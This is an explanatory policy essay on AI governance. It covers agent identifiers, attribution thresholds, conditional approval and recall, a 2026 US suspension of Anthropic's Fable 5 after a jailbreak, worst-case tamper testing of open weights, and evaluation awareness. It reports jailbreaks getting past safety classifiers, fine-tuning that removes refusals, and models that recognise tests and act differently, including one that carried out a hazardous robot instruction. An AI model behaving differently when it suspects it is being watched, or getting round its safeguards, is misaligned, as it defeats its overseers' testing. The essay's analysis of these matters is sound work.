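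Identifiers for AI agents are meant to create better records before harm occurs. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or sending messages, so it deals with websites and companies that have no connection to its developer. In one possible scheme, an operator registers with an issuer and receives a cryptographic key. The agent signs its requests with the key, and the website checks the signature against a public register. If the agent commits fraud, the website has a record that leads to the operator. The identifier could also include the model's name and a user reference number that only the operator could match to a person.

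This approach has an advantage over watermarks when the weights are public, because it does not depend on anything inside the model. A bank can refuse to deal with unsigned agents whatever model they run on. But signatures cannot stop an agent from posing as a human visitor, and they do not address harms that involve no website, such as a model on someone's own laptop giving them instructions for making a weapon. A signature also proves only that someone used the operator's key. A thief could have stolen the key, the operator could have registered a false model name, or a malicious web page could have tricked the agent into acting against its user's wishes.

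### How much certainty each decision needs

How sure a regulator or court should be depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the probability that an attribution is correct, *b* the benefit of acting on a correct one and *c* the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means *p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

The costs in the first two rows below are invented, to show how far the threshold can move.

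| Decision | What someone has to establish | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the public | A model, or a family of models, is involved in a kind of harm | About 5%, if a needless warning costs a twentieth of what a justified one saves |
| Order a takedown | This particular file is the harmful model or descends from it | 25%, if a wrongful removal costs a third of what a justified one saves |
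| Win damages | This defendant is responsible for this loss | Above 50% in ordinary English and American civil cases |
| Convict | This person committed the offence, usually with intent | No official figure, but about 91% if convicting one innocent person is as bad as acquitting ten guilty ones |

If no better evidence were available in time, the one-in-eleven match would be enough to justify the warning in the first row, but not the actions in the rows below it. The agency can issue a warning without naming the suspected model, and can withdraw it. A takedown is easier to justify if it is temporary and the publisher can appeal quickly, because those conditions limit the harm from a mistake.

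Damages and convictions require evidence about a person or a company, and each step in tracing harm from a model to an operator to a user adds uncertainty. Suppose investigators are 90% sure of the model, 80% sure of the operator if they are right about the model, and 70% sure of the user if they are right about both. The chance that all three findings are correct is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. That would be borderline for a civil claim and well short of what a prosecution requires. Some legal rules ease the burden of proving causation, and some cases can skip a step. For example, a prosecutor with a suspect's saved prompts and a confession may not need to prove which model answered.

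### Shared models and many hands

Even when the model, the operator and the user are all known, it may be unclear who caused the harm. Suppose a developer publishes a base model, a hobbyist fine-tunes it on medical questions, someone else merges the result with a second model, and a start-up builds the merged model into a health app. The app recommends a dangerous dose and a patient takes it. None of the four intended this, but the app would not have given this particular answer without each of their contributions.

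The technical evidence may not show how much each party contributed to the harm. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, so the hobbyist may be at fault without having done anything unusual. They also describe flaws in a base model spreading to the many applications built on it, so the original developer may be at fault for harms in products it has never heard of. If every earlier version still exists, an investigator could put the patient's question to each one and see where the dangerous answer first appears. This would be useful evidence, but answers vary from one run to the next, and a flaw may emerge only when two models are combined. Casper and colleagues report that methods for tracing a model's ancestry have mostly dealt with models that have a single parent, and that measuring how much each of several parents contributed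 remains an unsolved problem.

Shared base models also make it harder to identify the product involved. If fifty apps use the same base and all inherit its mistake, a harmful answer containing that mistake can be traced to the base but not to a particular app. A lineage test can't narrow this down, because it only confirms that the apps' models are related.

Documentation could fill some of these gaps, but it rarely does. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, a page describing the model. But many models are trained partly on the outputs of other models, and developers rarely disclose this in any standard way. Someone building on such a model cannot tell whether its tendency to refuse or comply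 came from its developer or from another company's model. Chae and colleagues call this a "hidden heritage problem". A lineage test based on weights may not detect this kind of influence, because the newer model was trained on the older one's answers rather than built from its weights.

### The privacy cost of identification

Identifying models intrudes least on privacy, and identifying users intrudes most. A watermark that is the same in every copy of a model reveals nothing about who used the model, although it may expose someone who wanted to hide that they had used AI. Companies that sell AI services usually have a registered name already, so requiring it in an agent identifier reveals little new about them. A record that ties a person's legal name to their prompts is much more intrusive, because people ask models about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Such a record could also expose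 a whistleblower or a journalist's source, and anyone who stole the database would have every user's prompts and legal name.

Identifying every user is also less useful than it seems, because the people with the most to hide can use stolen accounts, as the senders of the LAMEHUG emails did, or switch to a private copy of a model.

One compromise is to let websites see only that an agent is registered, while the issuer of its identifier keeps the operator's identity and discloses it under a court order. This hides operators' identities from websites but not from the issuer, or from a government whose courts approve every request. Registration seems reasonable for operators who serve the public or send agents to act on other people's systems, because a stranger harmed by them may need someone to hold responsible. It is much harder to justify for everyone who runs a model at home, since a regulator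 could not enforce the requirement against the few people it was meant to catch.

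## Conditional approval and the power to withdraw it

Conditional approval lets a developer release a system on evidence too thin to justify permanent approval, because the regulator can withdraw permission if it learns that the system is causing harm. This is often sensible, since refusing a useful system deprives people of its benefits, and some facts about a system emerge only once many people use it. But the arrangement depends on the regulator learning of the harm and on withdrawal stopping it.

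### An illustration

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on detection and recall. A regulator must approve or refuse a system that may be safe or harmful. A safe system yields a benefit of *b* a year indefinitely, and a harmful one causes harm of *L* a year. The harm is detected at a rate of *d* times a year, so detection takes 1 ÷ *d* years on average. A recall then removes a share *r* of the harm. Future benefits and harms are discounted at a rate of *i* a year.

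A safe system is then worth *b* ÷ *i*. The harm from a harmful one has two parts. The part that recall can remove lasts only until detection and amounts to *rL* ÷ (*i* + *d*). The rest continues for good and amounts to (1 − *r*)*L* ÷ *i*. Added together, they give:

expected discounted harm = *L*(*i* + (1 − *r*)*d*) ÷ (*i*(*i* + *d*))

If *p* is the probability that the system is harmful, approval is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) times the value of a safe system exceeds *p* times the expected harm. The table uses *b* = 10, *L* = 100 and *i* = 0.05, so a safe system is worth 200, and a harmful one does ten times as much harm each year as a safe one does good.

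| Detection rate (*d*) | Share of harm that recall removes (*r*) | Expected discounted harm | Approval pays if the chance of a harmful system is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year | All | 49 | 80% |
| 2 a year | 90% | 244 | 45% |
| 2 a year | Half | 1,024 | 16% |
| 2 a year | None | 2,000 | 9% |
| Once in 5 years | All | 400 | 33% |
| Never | Any | 2,000 | 9% |

With complete recall and detection after six months on average, the regulator could approve a system with an 80% chance of being harmful. If recall removes none of the harm, the highest acceptable chance is 9%, whether detection takes a week or never happens. If recall removes half the harm, instant detection would raise that limit only from 16.3% to 16.7%. Detection is therefore worth little without recall, and a regulator that cannot withdraw a model may do better to spend its money on something other than improved monitoring.

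However, a recall can reduce harm without deleting the model. If warnings and software patches prevent half the harm, *r* is 0.5 even though every copy is still running. For downloaded weights, measures like these may be the only way to raise *r* much above zero.

The calculation leaves out mistaken recalls, which matter much less when the regulator can reverse them. If false alarms permanently removed safe systems from use after five years on average, a safe system would be worth 40 instead of 200, and the limit in the first row would fall from 80% to 45%. If a false alarm instead took the system offline for three weeks every year, the limit would fall only to 79%.

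The calculation also assumes that harm accumulates steadily. If a system does most of its damage in a single event, such as an attack on a power grid, a recall after the event comes too late to prevent that damage. Approval on thin evidence is much harder to defend for such risks.

### When approval should be lenient

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) studies the same trade-off with learning both before and after approval. Testing before approval costs money, whereas gathering evidence after approval has no direct cost but lets a bad product do damage in the meantime. In the paper's model, an ideal regulator keeps updating the probability that the product is good and uses three thresholds. Before approval, it abandons the product if the probability falls below the lowest threshold and approves it if the probability reaches the highest. After approval, it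 withdraws the product if the probability drops to the middle threshold, so a product needs stronger evidence to enter the market than to stay there.

Firms do not share the regulator's aims, because they don't bear all the damage from a bad product. In the model, an unregulated firm would release its product immediately and never withdraw it. But firms also don't capture all the benefits of a good product, so they may give up testing one that society would want. Henry and colleagues conclude that when these wider benefits are large, the regulator should shield the firm from liability and lower its standards for both approval and withdrawal to encourage testing. When the wider benefits are small, the regulator should keep to the ideal standards and use liability to discourage excessive experimentation.

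This is a weak argument for leniency towards downloadable weights, even though open models have large benefits that their developers do not capture. In Henry and colleagues' model, a withdrawal order ends the harm at no cost. They built on an older model by the statistician Abraham Wald, in which adoption is final and all learning has to come before it. Publishing weights is closer to Wald's problem than to theirs.

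Between these extremes are decisions that a regulator can reverse, but only at great expense. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses cases in which useful information arrives only after an activity has begun, when undoing it is costly. For example, separating merged companies is expensive. The paper sets out when a regulator should commit in advance not to revisit its decision. A right to reopen an AI system's approval is therefore not automatically an improvement, because it creates uncertainty for everyone who has built on the system.

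### What approval needs in order to work

The usual model for approving AI systems is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires companies to test a new drug and can refuse to let them sell it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether advanced AI meets the conditions that make this workable:

- The regulator can identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule, whereas fine-tuning or new surrounding software can turn an approved AI model into something with different risks.
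- It knows which firms are involved. The original developers of large AI models are well known, but those who modify or deploy them may not be, and few have staff whose job is to deal with a regulator.
- Tests can measure the danger. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades in large samples of patients. AI evaluators have no comparable data on catastrophic risks and may not have imagined all of them.
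- Firms cannot easily test or sell the product in secret. Drug trials involve hospitals and ethics rules, and insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments. A small laboratory could train or modify a model without anyone noticing.

Carpenter and Ezell see the greatest obstacles as the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and release and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not conclude that approval is impossible for AI, because drug regulation also took decades to acquire the methods and institutions it needed. The 1906 US drug law let the federal government inspect products already on sale and remove them, but gave it no veto over new drugs. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and made proof of effectiveness compulsory in 1962. The United States therefore learned to approve drugs while it had the power to remove them. A regulator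 of downloadable models could not learn in the same way, because models it approved by mistake would stay in circulation.

Such a regulator would still have some influence over developers who plan to release another model. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable company has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with the FDA. An AI regulator could likewise delay or refuse the next model from a developer that broke the conditions attached to its last one. This would threaten a large company that releases models regularly, but not an anonymous group that publishes one modified model and disappears.

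### Accelerated approval of medicines

The closest precedent for approving on limited evidence is the FDA's accelerated approval programme, which dates from 1992. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or never takes place.

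Cancer drugs have a mixed record under conditional approval. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, 63% had become regular approvals, 22% were no longer in force and 15% were still awaiting a decision. Only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. The FDA had converted some of the others on the basis of further surrogate evidence. The share of approvals "later confirmed" therefore depends on whether confirmation means a regulator's decision or a benefit that patients would notice.

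Many confirmatory trials also run late. In September 2022, the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals since the programme began. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had missed at least one original completion date. Follow-up studies in general are often slow to finish. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to carry out further studies. A company can keep selling the drug in the meantime, so it has little reason to hurry a study that might end its sales.

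Withdrawing a conditional approval can take years, even when the evidence against the product is clear. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, and the agency proposed withdrawal the following year, but the manufacturer contested the proposal and the approval lasted until April 2023.

Congress addressed these problems in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Companies have to report on progress every six months, and the agency has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Of these changes, the power to require that a trial be under way before approval looks the most useful for AI. A regulator has the most bargaining power just before approval, when the developer wants something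 from it, so it should get any monitoring system or further test started then.

Medicines have the important advantage that recall works well, although it is slow to begin. Once the FDA withdraws a drug, pharmacies stop stocking it and insurers stop paying for it. In the illustration, detection after five years instead of six months lowers the limit from 80% to 33%, still far above the 9% for a system that no one can recall.

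### Utah's prescribing pilot

An AI system can satisfy both requirements if it operates in a narrow enough setting. On October 5, 2026, a pilot began in Utah that allows an AI from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and review loosens in stages:

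1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. A physician reviews the decisions after the fact, up to the 500th patient.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

Utah can loosen its review because every decision leaves a record that a doctor can examine. Reviewers in the early stages also know the total number of cases, which is unknown for downloaded models, so they can estimate an error rate. If they found no serious errors in the first 100 cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If they found none in 500, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. That seems low enough to start reviewing only a sample of cases when the worst likely outcome is an unsuitable skin cream, but it would not be for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

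The same schedule would not work for a medical model that anyone could download. A regulator could inspect the first 500 answers at a clinic that agreed to take part, but it could not draw a weekly sample from other users.

### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

The most dramatic use of a withdrawal power over AI so far involved two hosted models that no one had formally approved. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. A June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government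 early access to such models.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and the company's.

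On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours of receiving the letter.

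The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Fable had written code to exploit one in only a single case, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. If these tests were sound, the jailbreak added very little risk. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it at the time.

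The government restored access in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of trusted partners, and to foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Fable stayed offline for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he did not elaborate.

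On June 30, the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three commitments that Lutnick gave as the basis for his decision. Anthropic would:

- proactively detect and address security risks;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

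Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who also saw the letter, report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the company's commitments more specifically. It promised to give designated government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to help develop a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. By July, Anthropic was operating under something close to conditional approval, although it had never applied for any.

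### How well the recall worked

The Fable case is strong evidence that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn quickly and almost completely. A single letter to one company ended access for hundreds of millions of people in an evening. The recall could not retrieve what users had already produced, such as exploit code written during the three days the models were available. But Anthropic had required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so it would have had some chance of finding earlier misuse.

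The recall was also imprecise. The government restricted access by foreigners, but American users lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. A provider can withdraw a model from one group only if it can identify that group's members. If Anthropic had already verified its business customers, it might have been able to keep serving some of them. The government's later list of trusted partners made this possible for Mythos, but only after two weeks.

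If the shutdown was a mistake, it was reversible and lasted less than three weeks. In the illustration, a false alarm of that length barely affects whether approval is worthwhile. But a real interruption does more damage than the lost weeks of use, because businesses may stop relying on a service that can disappear without warning. Axios reports that the loss of Mythos also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities.

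The same order would have had very different results for other kinds of release. Anthropic could not have switched off Claude Gov in the Pentagon's networks, because only the Pentagon and its contractors could do that. If Fable's weights had been downloadable, the order would not have reached copies held by others. Reddie observes that open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because no one can contain them after publication. US export rules also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

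This difference could make AI use harder to monitor, because each unexpected recall gives customers a reason to prefer models that no government can switch off. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the US power a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. Customers who reacted by downloading open weights would move from systems that their provider can monitor to ones that it cannot. There is no good evidence yet on how many did so.

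### Withdrawal without published criteria

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company immediately and without public consultation. Governments have good reasons to hold a power like this, but those reasons justify a short emergency order better than restrictions that last "until further notice". A regulator cannot list every dangerous discovery in advance, publishing the details of a jailbreak could help attackers, and months of public consultation would be too slow for an urgent flaw.

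Without published criteria, a developer cannot know what it must do to avoid a recall. Anthropic and its critics agree that no current model can resist every jailbreak, so a rule that allowed withdrawal over any jailbreak would remove all advanced models from the market. The government presumably had a higher threshold in mind but did not state it, so other developers learned little about what to fix. Even after the models came back, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that nobody knew what had made them too dangerous or what would make them safe enough.

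Unexplained discretion also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, whose head, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. He calls the letter "standardless" and argues that Congress should establish meaningful standards and a defined process. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that third-party assessment showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism. The company therefore objected to how the government had used the power, rather than to the power itself.

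Usable criteria would not have to reveal how a jailbreak works. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four questions:

1. How far does it take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
2. For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
3. How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
4. How easily can someone find or obtain it?

The first question is about marginal risk, and going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would have scored low. A regulator shouldn't let a developer grade its own model, but it could use a scale like this with independent testers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the Commerce Department publish guidance on what the threat is, what a company has to do to remove it, and how likely other models are to have the same problem. Outsiders could then judge whether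 the department was treating companies consistently.

The Trump administration had still not released its framework for advanced models by mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, 2026). Some legislators want to write shutdown powers into law. A Democrat and a Republican introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July (DW, *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models*, 2026), and the FRONTIER Act contains emergency suspension powers.

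A statute would also settle whether the government had the authority to act as it did. Export law normally covers goods, software or technical information that reaches a foreign country or person. Fable's users receive its answers but never the model itself. Mayer Brown points to official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 under which remote use of software was not an export. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can extract some of the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's essay finds this analogy weak, because the export rules also exclude other software whose source code people can laboriously reconstruct. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which ended the immediate problem without settling the legal question.

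### Does licensing weights restrain speech?

In the United States, a requirement to obtain permission before publishing weights could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts there are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of penalising them afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, although they think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights themselves.

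Supporters of First Amendment protection make several arguments. An essay in Lawfare treats language models as "pure speech" because people build them from expression and use them to produce more of it. On this view, a restriction would have to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' right to make editorial choices about training data and safeguards. His argument mainly concerns what models produce, so a court could accept it and still hold that the model itself, a file of several hundred billion numbers, is not speech.

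Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. This is persuasive when applied to someone who downloads a model to run a customer service chatbot, but less so for researchers who study the weights to learn how a model works and may need to share them to explain or check a finding.

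The best-known precedent is a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, partly because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so the 1999 opinion is not binding. In 2001, another appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did. A court that followed this reasoning could treat model weights as speech and still allow the government to restrict the most dangerous ones.

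Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends designing any licensing system as though they were. The Supreme Court set limits on licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to impose a lasting ban, and bear the burden of proving that the ban was justified. An AI regulator could accept similar limits and still be able to act. It would have to publish its criteria and give reasons for its decisions, and it could not keep a developer waiting indefinitely. These protections would also have addressed many of the complaints about the Fable order.

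Supporters of licensing can argue that punishment after publication, the usual alternative to prior restraint, works badly for weights because the copies remain even if a court fines the developer. But the Supreme Court has not treated irreversibility as sufficient grounds for prior restraint. In 1971 it allowed newspapers to publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had failed to justify stopping publication, even though no later ruling could have made them secret again. A licensing rule for all weights would be vulnerable to the same objection, while one limited to models that had shown dangerous abilities in testing would be much easier to defend.

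## Testing before release when it must carry the whole decision

If a licensing rule covers only dangerous models, regulators need a way to identify those models before anyone publishes their weights. Monitoring and recall can do little after release, so regulators have to base the decision on test results alone, and the tests have to cover versions of the model that nobody has made yet.

A provider can test a hosted model as customers will use it, with its filters, monitoring and trained refusals in place. For open weights, Tse and colleagues recommend testing for the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced team could extract by modifying the model. A developer who publishes weights cannot supply hobbyists without also supplying professional criminals, so testers should assume the strongest plausible attacker.

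### Ten thousand clean tests

Suppose a developer gives a model 10,000 test prompts and gets no harmful answers. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

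A failure rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To bring the upper limit down to one failure per billion uses, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

Even the 0.03% figure holds only if the tests resemble real use and nobody has modified the model. People who want a harmful answer look for the model's weaknesses, so their prompts do not resemble a random sample. They can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.03% chance of success, someone who made 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If an attacker fine-tunes the model so that it stops refusing, the original test result no longer applies.

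Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who made this point to the Canadian House of Commons and did not expect more investment to change it soon. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that ruling out the next level of capability might soon be "difficult or impossible". Opus 4.6 is a closed model, but a developer with the same doubts about an open-weight model would have to resolve them before releasing the weights or accept the risk.

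### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI ran an unusually thorough worst-case test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The company's researchers played an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They also used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few real attackers would have.

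The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

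In biology, the modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The modified model scored below o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the modified model did not reach "High" in either field.

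This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because the researchers had already removed the safeguards that an attacker would remove. However, OpenAI ran the test, set the pass mark and made the decision itself, although outside groups gave feedback. Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they might have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try training the model on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data.

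The cybersecurity result is also likely to become outdated. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too soon. Better software around the model might correct some of these, and anyone can add it to the same weights years later. A worst-case test measures what an attacker could do with the methods available at the time, so a regulator should require a margin between the result and the danger level. Regulators have no established way to decide how large that margin should be.

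Results also depend on the imagined attacker, which developers often leave vague. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would stop a developer from choosing a weaker attacker after seeing the results, and would let a regulator compare two models that had both "passed".

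### Safeguards that survive tampering

If a model's worst case is too dangerous, the developer can try to build in safeguards that are hard to remove. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious. The evidence so far suggests that safeguards added late in training are still easy to remove.

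*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. The models had up to 8 billion weights, and five were versions of a Llama model with special defences added by other researchers. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. Every model, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

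The rating measures willingness more than ability. The results show that a regulator should give almost no credit for refusals when assessing misuse of open weights, but they do not show that any of the 21 models is dangerous, because a small model can give a detailed and convincing answer that would not work. The regulator should also be cautious about inventors' tests of their own defences. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, but that the best defences lasted several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

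Alternatively, developers can try to keep the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The strictest filter discarded 8% to 9% of documents, many of them harmless. A more selective method, which used a small AI system to review suspicious documents, added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

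The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered models on questions about hazardous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects. They resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid a rival safeguard.

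The filtered models could still use the relevant information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Adding a second safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can search for the information could also read it themselves, so the model might add little. That is more reassuring about isolated facts than about a model that can explain difficult material to a novice or combine it from many sources.

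The experiments also fell far short of testing the worst case. The models were small, and multiple-choice questions about biology are only a proxy for the ability to cause harm. Each hostile fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. A safeguard that withstands an attack of that size could still fail against a determined state or company.

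OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in the same way. Casper and colleagues suggest that success depends on the details of the filtering and on the subject. Filtering out a whole technical field seems to work better than filtering out a niche topic or a general tendency such as toxicity. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. For now, a developer could reasonably cite filtering as part of the case for releasing a model that did badly on biology tests after tampering, but filtering would be a poor substitute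 for those tests.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 12 models could tell tests from real use, by asking them to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random example of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each company did better than its predecessors.

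The researchers asked the models directly, so this shows that models can recognise tests but not how often they do so unprompted. Other evidence suggests that unprompted recognition is fairly common. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding test, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

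It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested how safely models control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where it appeared to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, testers would measure an unsafe rate of 36% instead of 39% when the model suspected a fifth of the tests, and 24% when it suspected all of them. But the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed from the rest, and the researchers found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

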